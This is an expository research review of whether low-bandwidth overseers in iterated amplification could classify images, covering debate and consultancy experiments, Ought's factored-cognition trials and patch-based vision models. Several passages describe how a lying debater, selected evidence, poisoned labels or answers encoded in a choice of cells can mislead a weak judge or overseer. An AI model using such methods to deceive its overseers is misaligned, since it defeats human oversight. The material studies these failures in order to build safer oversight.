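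Her example of a blind labeller is closer to the copy's position. A text-only explanation would have to tell this person how to go through the picture pixel by pixel, calculate where the edges are, and build up from there, so it would be extremely long.

Barnes's alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind labeller could run the network and reason from its outputs about ears, tails and coats. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. A false note could still fit the data. If every husky is on snow, a note calling the snow detector a husky detector fits just as well as the correct one. But someone who saw that ears, tail and coat contributed nothing to the "husky" signal could reject the note as implausible.

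This could give a group some of the understanding that gradient descent in small steps lacks. Barnes leaves open whether notes can explain a network well enough for people to use everything it has learned. She mentions OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images that show what parts of vision networks respond to, as encouraging evidence. The team that made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. So people can learn visual distinctions from a network, at least when they can look at whole images.

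Christiano hoped to use explanations longer than one person could read. An explanation might fill a library, with two debaters quoting the parts relevant to a particular photograph, or it might be trillions of words long, with another model producing each part on request. He later moved away from such long texts, writing in the comments on his post that an explanation good enough to compete with a neural network would probably be about as large as the network's weights and look quite a lot like them. Finding one that people could use seemed very hard to him, and he thought the task might partly restate the original problem.

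Barnes also discussed the method on AXRP in April 2021 as an addition to debate. A later explanation, *notes on learning the prior*, treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for making AI safe.

### Attacks on the finished classifier

A reader, Viktoria Malyasova, asked Christiano whether an image classifier trained by his method on a randomly divided set of pictures would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. He said the finished network would have the same weakness as existing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because it too imitates the overseer's judgements.

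Small inputs don't prevent this, because the trained network reads the whole photograph even if the copies read only a few pixels each while they produce the labels. Someone might make the network answer "Ruth" by very slightly changing many pixels in a photograph of Helen. That would be a safety failure, but it wouldn't contradict the claim about accuracy, since the network could still be as accurate as a person on ordinary photographs.

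Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, raised a related problem about rare failures. Suppose people check N answers during training and then use the network to answer 10N more questions. If it gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions on average, there is about a 10% chance of seeing one in training and about a 63% chance of at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need some other remedy.

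### Whether the small steps add anything

Dai doubted that an amplified group would improve on ordinary machine learning. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he argued that the early copies do little more than follow literal instructions. If the knowledge comes from outside the group, why not train a network on it directly?

One reply was that people may know a way to do a task that is safe but far too slow to use, and that amplification and distillation could make it practical. Dai pointed out that a program could replace the human overseer, and that there might be better ways to speed up that particular program. Christiano agreed that another method would be fine if it could compete with existing learning techniques, but he knew of none.

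The other reply was that people can do more with small inputs than a hand-written program can. Christiano gave the example of a copy that receives only the words "humans", "age" and "ocean" and must state a fact connecting them. It might answer that young humans can't swim in the ocean. A copy uses the same sort of common sense when it suggests that a smile widens the mouth, or doubts that a dark background means the person is Ruth. An ordinary network trained only on the album doesn't have this common sense to steer it towards faces rather than backgrounds.

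This advantage is real but depends on someone having a candidate difference in mind. General knowledge about faces doesn't tell a copy which detail separates these two women. Dai imagined the same difficulty with a concept that linguists hadn't discovered yet. If the group could invent the concept, he thought, it could presumably do science in general. But then almost no failure could count against the scheme, because its defenders could always say the group would eventually invent whatever it lacked. Christiano replied that ordinary learning systems manage without scientific research, and that the group should use whatever mechanism those systems use. The remaining problem is to find a safe version of that mechanism.

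### Consulting someone who can see

Dai's worry about outside experts applies if the album has no names and the group has to ask Helen's mother. An altered photograph might manipulate her if she looks at whole pictures, but she can't tell her daughter from her niece if she sees only six pixels at a time.

Christiano replied in *Prize for probable problems* that any useful source of information might be harmful, whether an AI learns from it or only consults it. He compared such a source to a message from aliens. People would face the same decision about that message without any AI. The right precautions depend on the source. He accepted that the system could still end up harmful, but didn't think this was a particularly important part of the problem.

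Labels seem less dangerous than the lessons Dai had in mind, which were about how to be helpful and keep the user in control. Helen's mother sees a whole photograph but answers with one of two names, so two hundred answers contain at most 200 bits, and none is long enough to be a persuasive argument. She could still do damage by writing the wrong names. If an attacker got her to write "Ruth" on every photograph with a small white square in the corner, the group might learn that rule. Asking several relatives separately would help with careless mistakes, but the same altered photograph might fool them all.

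### What the group has to compete with

Christiano gave $5,000 of his prize money, the largest award, to Dai's essay and the discussion around it. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Dai argued that amplification could not both be safe and perform as well as the best systems, because it would have to divide tasks finely to be safe and less finely to perform that well. A rival could use the same scheme with larger pieces and keep the overseer's skills. Dai thought it was close to cheating to compare the safe version only with systems that had also given up those skills.

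Christiano answered that he wants to match particular learning algorithms. Human skill is one of the outside sources that may be harmful, and anyone who uses it has to make it safe separately. By this standard, the group has to do as well as a network trained on the same 200 photographs, but not necessarily as well as someone who has known Ruth and Helen for years.

That is a lower standard than matching a person with normal sight. A person might learn to tell two strangers apart using only a handful of photographs, far too few to train a network from scratch. The two standards differ less when there are many labelled examples, so success with common categories such as cats and dogs wouldn't guarantee success with two similar faces.

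Christiano wanted the extra cost to be a shrinking fraction of the total as systems grow. If it grew as the square root, for example, a system costing $1 million would need an extra $1,000, and one costing $1 trillion an extra $1 million. He would be pessimistic if the extra cost stayed at one or ten times the price of the ordinary system, and the approach would be doomed if the extra cost grew faster than that price. In the toy experiments, amplification roughly doubled the computation per question. Large systems with the same ratio would miss his target, though the experiments weren't meant to find the lowest possible ratio.

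A later commenter, apparently Hubinger in 2019, thought a low-bandwidth overseer was "unlikely to be competitive". He wanted the idea to work, but expected we would instead need something like a version of HCH that filters out strange inputs. He gave no argument or measurement for this. The person he was answering asked whether anyone had written up the reasons and whether Christiano agreed, since Christiano had last seemed evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer.

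## Controlled experiments with narrow views and small subtasks

Researchers have tested parts of the idea separately. In some experiments, a trained network classifies an image from a few pixels. Others split a task into many small steps, but the task involves text, code or graphs. None of the experiments described here splits image classification into a tree of small questions while limiting how much of the image is visible at every step. In the closest one, researchers ran a network with a narrow view on many pieces of the same image and combined the answers, which worked well for handwritten digits but poorly for photographs.

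### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2018, using the white-on-black digits of MNIST. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from a few random pixels that were not black, and then left it unchanged. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four, compared with about 10% for guessing.

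Two programs that could see the whole picture then debated each digit, one claiming the true label and the other a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and could choose which pixels to show but not alter them. To choose a move, a program tried 10,000 possible continuations and ran the judge on the pixels that each would reveal.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
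| Debate, where the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong label | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, where the liar must name one false label in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The judge alone had to pick one label out of ten. In the debates with a named lie, it only had to score the true label higher than the false one, which random guessing would do half the time.

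The test was harder than it sounds because the liar could try all nine false labels and needed only one to work. A judge who tossed coins would resist all nine lies for only one digit in 512. The 88.9% figure is the share of digits for which no lie succeeded, and it doesn't measure how often a judge can name a digit from six pixels.

The middle row allows a fairer comparison, because the judge again chooses among all ten labels. Accuracy rose by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four, even though an opponent chose half the pixels to mislead the judge. With four pixels, the honest player won 51.0% of these games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second.

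Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against revealing black pixels, which stops an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink.

This judge falls just within the upper limit of 10³⁰ possible inputs for a low-bandwidth overseer. Six pixels out of 784, each in one of 255 shades, can form about 9 × 10²⁸ inputs. The lower limit of 10⁸ would allow only two pixels, even with 15 shades instead of 255. Saunders's conversion gave six pixels for the lower limit, but it counted only their shades. Here the input also includes each pixel's position, because the players can choose pixels from anywhere in the picture.

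The honest player had the true label from the start, so the experiment tests whether a player can defend the truth to a judge who sees very little, as in the game Christiano played by hand. It does not test whether anyone can find the label from such limited views.

### Four cells out of 36

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a larger version of the experiment with MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten categories. The researchers shrank each picture, divided it into 36 cells, and trained a small network, the judge, to classify it from four random cells. They trained a second network on whole pictures for comparison.

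| | Whole picture | Four random cells | Four ideal cells | Average over all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2% | 60.6% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Clothes | 90.5% | 66.7% | 90.5% | 79.4% |
| Photographs | 70.9% | 39.3% | 70.2% | 49.1% |

With ideal cells, the judge did almost as well as the network that saw everything. The researchers found these cells by running the second network on the whole picture, then searching all 58,905 possible sets of four cells for the one that made the judge most confident in that network's answer. The judge's performance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that four cells contain nearly all the evidence needed.

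It takes about 3.3 bits to name one of ten categories, and a choice among 58,905 sets of cells can convey nearly 16. A selector who knew the answer could therefore encode it in the choice of cells, even if the cells contained little real evidence. The compressor in the PICO experiments could do the same.

### Many narrow views added together

The last column of the table is more useful for evaluating amplification, because nobody who has seen the whole picture chooses the cells. A program runs the judge on every set of four cells, averages the scores for each category, and picks the category with the highest average.

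This raised accuracy on digits from 60.6% to 93.5%, closing 85% of the gap between a single random view and the whole picture. It closed 53% of the gap for clothes and 31% for photographs. The whole-picture accuracy is that of a small network, not people, and the network classified only 70.9% of the photographs correctly.

Low-bandwidth copies could easily do the averaging because it is ordinary addition, and they wouldn't need all 58,905 views. In a further run with separately trained networks, averaging gave 45.8% accuracy on photographs with 144 random views and 46.1% with either 1,296 or all of them. A network that saw the whole picture got 67.4%.

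Adding copies soon stopped helping, and accuracy levelled off about 21 points below that of the network with the full view, probably because the copies don't really work together. No judge can respond to a pattern spread over five or more cells, and nothing found in one view affects which cells are examined next. Copies in an amplified group could ask one another questions, so the plateau shows a limit of this arrangement, not of amplification in general.

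The researchers also made a harder version of each collection, in which every category has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. On these versions, a linear classifier can do no better than guess. Averaging the narrow views still gave 94.7% accuracy on the altered digits, so the judges must be responding to combinations of pixels within their four cells.

That result needs some caution because the alteration depends on each picture's true category and may leave clues to it. The network with the full view correctly classified 97.0% of the altered clothing pictures, compared with 90.5% of the originals.

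### An adviser who chooses the evidence

Averaging gives every view equal weight. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a program selects evidence to persuade the judge. The program commits to a category, runs the judge on the possible sets of four cells, and shows the set that scores highest for that category. It has no knowledge of its own, and it selects cells the same way whether or not the category is correct.

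To vary how hard the program searched, the researchers used a quantilizer, a rule that picks at random from a pool of the best options. If the pool includes every option, the program's choice of category is the same as the average over all views, and if it includes only the best one, the program searches as hard as it can.

A stronger search made the answers worse in all six collections. The figures below show how often the program committed to the right category. Each debate has four turns, and an opponent chooses every other cell.

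| | Average over all views | Consultancy at full strength | Debate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothes | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothes, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The decline ranged from 3.1 points for digits to 22.8 points for altered digits. Every cell the judge saw was genuine, but with 58,905 sets to choose from, the program could often find one that made a wrong category look convincing. The judge's training had not prepared it for such sets.

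This matters for a low-bandwidth overseer's safety as well as its accuracy. The judge's average performance on random cells did not predict how badly it would do on chosen ones, which supports Christiano's plan to have testers deliberately look for attacks.

Adding an opponent removed most of the damage. At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But even with the best quantilizer setting for each collection, debate was never more than 2.9 points ahead of the plain average over all views. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the first player away from rare misleading sets of cells. They found little sign of the advantage that complexity theory predicts for debate.

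### Judges trained for the game

The judge in those games had learned from random cells, so it treated the players' choices as if they were random. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the games. At each step, the players found their best moves against the current judge, and training then adjusted the judge towards choosing the true category. In every version of the game, the players could try 1,296 combinations of cells per picture.

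Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when the judge saw the category that the first player had claimed. Accuracy on digits was about 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate. On altered clothes, it was 75.5% and 76.1%. Debates with four turns did worse than those with two in almost every case, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

When the judge didn't see the claim, consultancy reached 95.8% accuracy on digits and the best debate judge reached 92.3%. The debate judge benefited from knowing which player had revealed each cell. When the researchers mixed up the players' cells as a control, its accuracy fell to 87.0%, and in debates with four turns it fell from 85.2% to 73.7%.

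One set of rules failed because it could leave both players with no reason to reveal useful cells. The second player had to name a category immediately after the first, and each player's score depended on how far its category beat the other's. If the first player's case was strong, the second did best by naming the same category, which fixed the score at zero. The judge's accuracy on digits fell to about 58%, roughly what it would get from random cells. Accuracy recovered when the second player named a category only after all four cells were visible.

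Judges that saw the claim learned to accept it nearly every time. This does not necessarily make them easy to deceive, because a judge loses accuracy in training whenever it accepts a false claim that the cells could have exposed. The player therefore has to find a category that the judge will still accept after seeing the cells, and this is usually the true one.

The consultant can open any cell, but nothing in the system recognises the picture as a whole. The consultant scores each of the ten categories with each of its 1,296 sets of cells and commits to the highest-scoring combination. A group of low-bandwidth copies could do this too. Scoring the combinations would take 12,960 calls, and keeping track of the best score would take about as many again. That is about 26,000 calls in total, fewer than the 31,387 that the linear classifier for digits needs.

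The views would have to be small, however. Four cells fit within the limit of 10³⁰ inputs only if each contains at most five pixels in 16 shades of grey, so the whole picture could have no more than 180 pixels. The stricter limit of 10⁸ inputs would rule out four cells even with one pixel each, because the choice of cells uses up most of that limit.

On the altered clothing images, searching for the best view worked much better than averaging. In the further run, a judge trained for consultancy got 76.6%, compared with 64.6% for averaging and 95.4% for a network that saw the whole image. On photographs, the judge did barely better than averaging, with 47.0% against 46.1%. A better way of combining narrow views can therefore help a lot with some images, but this one did little to close the gap with the full view on photographs.

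### Letting the players send symbols

Members of an amplified group pass on conclusions, such as "there is an ear on the left", as well as pixels. The researchers tried a minimal version of this by letting the players attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell they revealed. The symbols initially had no meaning, and the judge could learn to use them in any way that improved its accuracy.

The symbols made no useful difference to the judge's accuracy, which changed by between −1.0 and +0.3 points across two collections and three versions of the game. The players used the symbols and the judge responded to them, but the first player's symbols mostly repeated its claimed category, which the judge already knew.

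Four bits can't hold much of an argument, and the players chose them only to win. A cooperative copy that had examined another part of the picture could send the judge new information. We can therefore learn little from the result about honest messages between copies.

The researchers point out that a judge with a narrow view but unlimited computing power would gain nothing from hearing arguments, because it could work out every argument from the evidence in front of it. Arguments are useful to a judge who lacks the computing power to do this. The researchers therefore suspect that debate may help most with tasks that take a lot of thought, and less with tasks where the judge can't see enough. A low-bandwidth copy has both problems, since it sees a few pixels and only looks up an answer.

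### Where the judges got their knowledge

The judges in both digit experiments learned to connect pixels with categories by ordinary training on labelled pictures. Irving and colleagues trained their six-pixel judge on 30,000 batches of 128 examples. Each judge is also a neural network, which could in principle be written as a lookup table, but the table would be extremely long. An amplified group would have to acquire the judges' knowledge in small steps or get it from someone else.

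On the test of computation, the experiments therefore support the claim much more strongly for digits than for photographs. They don't address the test of knowledge, because training on labelled data had already put the knowledge into the judge's weights. They also didn't let any judge break its question into smaller ones and ask for help, which is the feature that should make amplification powerful.

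### Debaters who see everything and a judge who sees nothing

More recent work replaces digits with questions about pictures, and the small judge with a language model. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two vision-language models debate before a text-only judge. The judge read each debater's description of the picture, then two rounds of argument. It was told to check whether the arguments were consistent, relevant and sufficient to support the answer.

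The questions came from three collections that test perception, mathematical reasoning about pictures, and college-level knowledge. The models debated only when their answers differed, and each defended the answer it had given, unlike the liar in the digit game. The table shows the average accuracy on those disputed questions for each of the four models.

| Model | Alone | With consultancy | With debate |
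|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The last row is the most informative, because much of the gain for the weaker models must come from debating a stronger opponent. Debate improved on the best model by 5.5 points but beat consultancy by only 0.6 points. When one debater was far better than the other, the judge's answers could be worse than the better model's own.

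The judge saw no pixels but read far too much text to count as a low-bandwidth overseer. Two descriptions of a picture and four arguments are well over the 38 words of English that even the generous limit allows. The debaters also processed the whole picture. Because the judge had no way to check a disputed pixel, a consistent lie could survive, whereas in the hand-played game a false statement about a pixel can cost a debater the round.

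A judge's accuracy doesn't show how much it relied on the image it was given. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) examines models that compare two answers about an image. It cites a finding that giving such judges the image improves their accuracy by less than 5% on one benchmark. The correct answer is often also the better written one, so a judge can do well from the text alone.

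One test is to change the image but not the text and see whether the verdict changes. But if the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the image or been unable to see the change. The paper proposes also checking whether the judge can spot a false statement about the original image.

Tests of an amplified group on photographs would need a similar check. If someone painted over a cat's ears and the group still said "cat", the group might have relied on other features, or no copy might have opened that part of the picture. A record of which pointers the copies opened would help distinguish these explanations.

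### Amplification on graphs and tables

Christiano and colleagues trained a network with amplification on five problems, none of which involved images. One was the shuffling problem, in which the overseer halves the number of shuffles. In the other four, the network also received a large input that the overseer never saw in full.

| What the network receives | Question | How the overseer splits it |
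|---|---|---|
| A list of 64 definitions, such as x = 3 or x = f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for the values of y and z, then look up f |
| A table of 64 entries, each −1, 0 or 1 | What do the entries in a given part add up to? | Ask for the total of each half and add them |
| A set of trees with 64 points, with one labelled point in each tree | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask the same question from there |
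| A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask how far it is from there, and add one |

The overseer could also ask a few basic questions, such as "Is there a link from x to y?", and always got a correct reply.

The last problem needed some trial and error because the model initially could not predict the first point on the way from x to y. The overseer took one suggestion from the model, plus either a second suggestion or a random neighbour of x. It checked that both points were linked to x, asked how far each was from y, and kept the closer one. Over time, improvements in the model's distance estimates and its choice of route reinforced each other. A group looking for an ear might similarly refine a rough guess about its position if it could tell which of two guesses was closer.

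The 64 entries in the adding problem can be read as an 8 by 8 grid of pixels in three shades, where each question is about the total brightness of some part of the grid. Halving the grid six times leaves a single pixel. By the end of training, the network could give the total for the whole grid in one step, although it had learned from an overseer who only ever added two numbers.

That overseer also meets the stricter size limit. There are 729 possible questions, and each half of the grid can have at most 65 different totals, so the overseer handles at most about 3.1 million different inputs. The experiment is direct evidence that a network can learn to answer questions about a whole input from an overseer who reads only small pieces of it, although Christiano and colleagues didn't present it as a test of low-bandwidth overseers.

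In this experiment, learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the overseer had to demonstrate how to split questions 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem. At 30 seconds each, a person could do this in 50 to 200 hours. Christiano and colleagues expect messier problems to need many more demonstrations, but they think learning to split a task will usually remain easier than learning to do it.

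Pictures would be harder in several ways, one of which is that they need more levels of splitting. The model made more mistakes on questions with more levels, because an answer at one level depends on several answers at the level below. The adding problem has six levels, whereas a picture of 128 by 128 pixels has fourteen if the copies halve it down to single pixels. If each answer in the tree were right 99.9% of the time and no mistake got corrected, all 127 answers in a six-level tree would be right about 88% of the time. A fourteen-level tree has 32,767 answers, so some would almost certainly be wrong.

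This means that a good way of splitting up a picture should tolerate errors. Classifying pictures may still be possible, because a few wrong pixels seldom make a picture of a cat look like a dog, and training can smooth out random mistakes.

Training also began with small versions of each problem and moved to a larger size whenever the model got at least 85% right. Thumbnails could serve as the small versions of photographs, though a shortcut that works on a thumbnail may fail on a piece of a larger picture. Someone must also choose a mixture of training questions that includes every kind of subquestion the overseer will ask. This is easy for sums, since every subquestion is another sum, but for a photograph the mixture would have to cover edges, corners, fur, shadows and whatever else the copies might ask about.

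### People working in ten-minute turns

A hand-written program split the questions in those experiments, but Ought tested whether people can split questions. Ought (2018) describes two software tools for this. Mosaic organises work as a tree of questions and answers, and Relay lets people organise it as they like.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports on 103 volunteer programmers who used Relay in late 2018 to work on mathematical puzzles that need a short program. Each person had ten minutes, then handed over the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four.

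The result is weaker evidence against small steps than it looks. Many chains were short, with only 25 having more than five people, and the players had little practice. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the teams with people working alone. One organiser later wrote that it was unclear whether to blame the puzzles, the teams or the software.

The failures are more informative. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. People could do that job well without understanding the rest of the puzzle, but somebody first had to see that it was the right job to do.

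Relay limited people's time but not their view, since each player could read everything written so far. A later experiment by Ought (2020) came closer to the position of a low-bandwidth copy. People checked arguments about film reviews, one step at a time. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported it with simpler claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

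Each judge then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported one of the simpler claims, and others judged whether the simpler claims, if true, supported the main one. At least four people judged every step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. Rejecting every claim would have got 51% right, because 25 of the claims were false. The method accepted only 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and missed the other 14 true claims. But Ought chose the rule for combining people's estimates after seeing the results, and two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%.

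The judges often disagreed about the same step, and they tended to believe whatever they read. They also overlooked missing evidence. In one case, the simpler claims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film had reached other countries, and that the film made political statements. The judges accepted the conclusion that the reviewer was glad the political statements had spread, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

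Some true claims failed because the evidence didn't fit into a short quotation. A quotation could have about 200 characters, and a review about 5,000. One review praised a film by describing several scenes over a paragraph, and no single sentence conveyed much approval. In another, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that the characters were at school, but details scattered through the review showed that they were adults.

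A dark patch in a photograph can mislead a copy in the same way. Ought expected larger trees of claims to help when the evidence is spread out, but its trees had only two levels, and the results didn't show whether two levels were better than one.

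## Vision systems that recognise images by other means

In the experiments with narrow views, adding up many glimpses of a small photograph was about 21 percentage points less accurate than seeing the whole picture. Larger networks with larger glimpses do much better. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNets, which score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the scores. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet's five best guesses out of 1,000 categories included the right one for 87.6% of photographs.

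A BagNet classifies images from small patches without using where an ear is in relation to a nose, so it recognises animals differently from people. But each patch contains over 26,000 bits, about 260 times as many as a low-bandwidth copy may read.

### Adding up small patches

For each patch, a network adapted from ResNet-50 converts the pixels into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts those into a score for each category. The BagNet averages each category's scores over all the patches, regardless of their position, and picks the category with the highest average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a system more evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

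Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared BagNets of three patch sizes with an ordinary ResNet-50. They also trained and tested all four networks on a harder set of photographs, which a program had repainted, each in the style of a random painting. This removed the original textures but mostly kept the large shapes.

| What each part sees | Bits, at 24 per pixel | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
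|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 1,944 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 6,936 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 26,136 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole picture, 224 × 224 (ResNet-50) | 1,204,224 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

In these percentages, an answer counts as right if the correct category is among the five best guesses. A person who picks one category from a list has to meet a stricter standard, so the figures don't show that a BagNet is as accurate as people.

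Even the smallest BagNet patch, 9 by 9 pixels, is far too large for a low-bandwidth copy. In 16 shades of grey it takes 324 bits, and the generous limit of 10³⁰ possible inputs allows only about 100. Black and white would take 81 bits and fit, but BagNets use colour patches, and losing that information would presumably make them much less accurate. The strict limit of 10⁸ inputs allows only 5 by 5 pixels in black and white.

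Low-bandwidth copies could easily combine the results from the patches. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's score for a category with a yes or no, accuracy fell by only three or four points at some cut-offs. If the patches of 33 by 33 pixels start eight pixels apart, a photograph contains 576 of them. The copies would have to count 576 votes for each of 1,000 categories, which takes 576,000 additions. Each copy would read a running total and one vote, so there would be only 1,154 possible inputs.

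The hard part is deciding how each patch should vote. A network trained on labelled photographs does this after processing the whole patch. BagNets processed about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, the network they are based on.

The separate scores do help an overseer, because they show which patches led to an answer. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera. In another case, pieces of green cucumber led a BagNet to label a photograph "Granny Smith" instead of "cleaver". A person who looked at those patches could see what had gone wrong, and could reject the rule about fingers as they might reject one about snow and huskies.

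The repainted photographs show the limits of adding up evidence from separate patches. When the photographs lost their usual textures, accuracy fell to 10.0% with the smallest patches, while the network that saw whole pictures reached 79.0%. Ordinary photographs contain much local evidence, and a system that only counts votes depends on it. Copies in an amplified group could also ask whether two distant edges belong to the same animal. A BagNet can't do this, so its results don't show how much such questions would help.

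### Texture, shape and newer networks

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks rely on shape or texture. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Three other networks chose the shape between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. After training on repainted photographs, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time.

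Later researchers have questioned how much this test shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them think of shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first point, reporting that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' preference for shape about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

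In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often couldn't recognise the textures in the original test. People's answers about the textures scored only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

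Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffled the pieces, or smoothed away the fine texture. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each person or network achieved on the original photographs.

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
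|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and of the networks tested it came closest to people. The older network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and cutting a photograph into 36 pieces often breaks those shapes. This is hard to reconcile with Brendel and Bethge's suggestion that ordinary networks may mostly add up local evidence, as BagNets do. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, larger than the largest BagNet patch, so a network that only added up patches should have lost less accuracy. However, the cuts create false edges, and Brendel and Bethge had already found that deeper networks combine distant parts of a picture more than shallow ones do.

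People kept about three-quarters of their accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. They too can often recognise an image without its overall shape, though they saw all the pieces at once.

Newer networks vary in how much they rely on shape rather than texture. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their very large network came closer to people's balance of shape and texture than any before it. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got a similar effect without a very large network. They started training on blurred, faded, low-contrast pictures and gradually made them clearer, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. One version chose the shape in 90% of cases, against 34% with ordinary training. Another chose it in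 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs, at 65.0% against 63.0%.

Smaller networks with ordinary training can still rely more on texture than on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this with TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and found that adding language guidance shifted the networks towards shape.

A stronger preference for shape doesn't make a network see as people do. According to *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), further training made a ResNet rely more on shape, but its mistakes became less like people's. Neither result is a problem for the claim about amplification, because a group only has to match people's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Reliance on texture would matter more if someone used the group on drawings or paintings.

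### Classifiers that use words or write programs

Some vision systems use features that people can name. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, a network first estimates from a photograph of a bird whether it has a white belly, a hooked bill and so on. A simpler classifier then names the species from those estimates alone. This resembles the system in which people answered questions about birds, except that a network gives the answers.

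Low-bandwidth copies could do the second stage, since they can combine the estimates one at a time. If a copy learned that the belly only looked grey because it was in shade, it could also correct that entry and recalculate the species. But the network in the first stage reads the whole photograph, and nobody has split the question of whether the belly is white into smaller questions.

The estimates may also carry information about more than the attributes they are named after. With 312 attributes and eight bits for each estimate, the first stage passes on 2,496 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. A network that learns both stages together could therefore use tiny differences in the "white belly" score to indicate the species. Limiting each estimate to yes or no would reduce the total to 312 bits, which could still encode the species.

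Another method starts from written descriptions. A language model lists what to look for in a hen, such as a red comb, a short beak and feathers. A network like CLIP scores how well each phrase fits the photograph, and the category with the highest average score wins. A low-bandwidth copy could write such phrases without seeing the picture, because "What does a hen look like?" is a short question. The method makes good use of knowledge that people can state, but it doesn't help with Ruth and Helen, whose differences nobody has described. If the phrases include the word "hen", CLIP may match the photograph to the name rather than to features like the comb, so a fair test would leave the names out.

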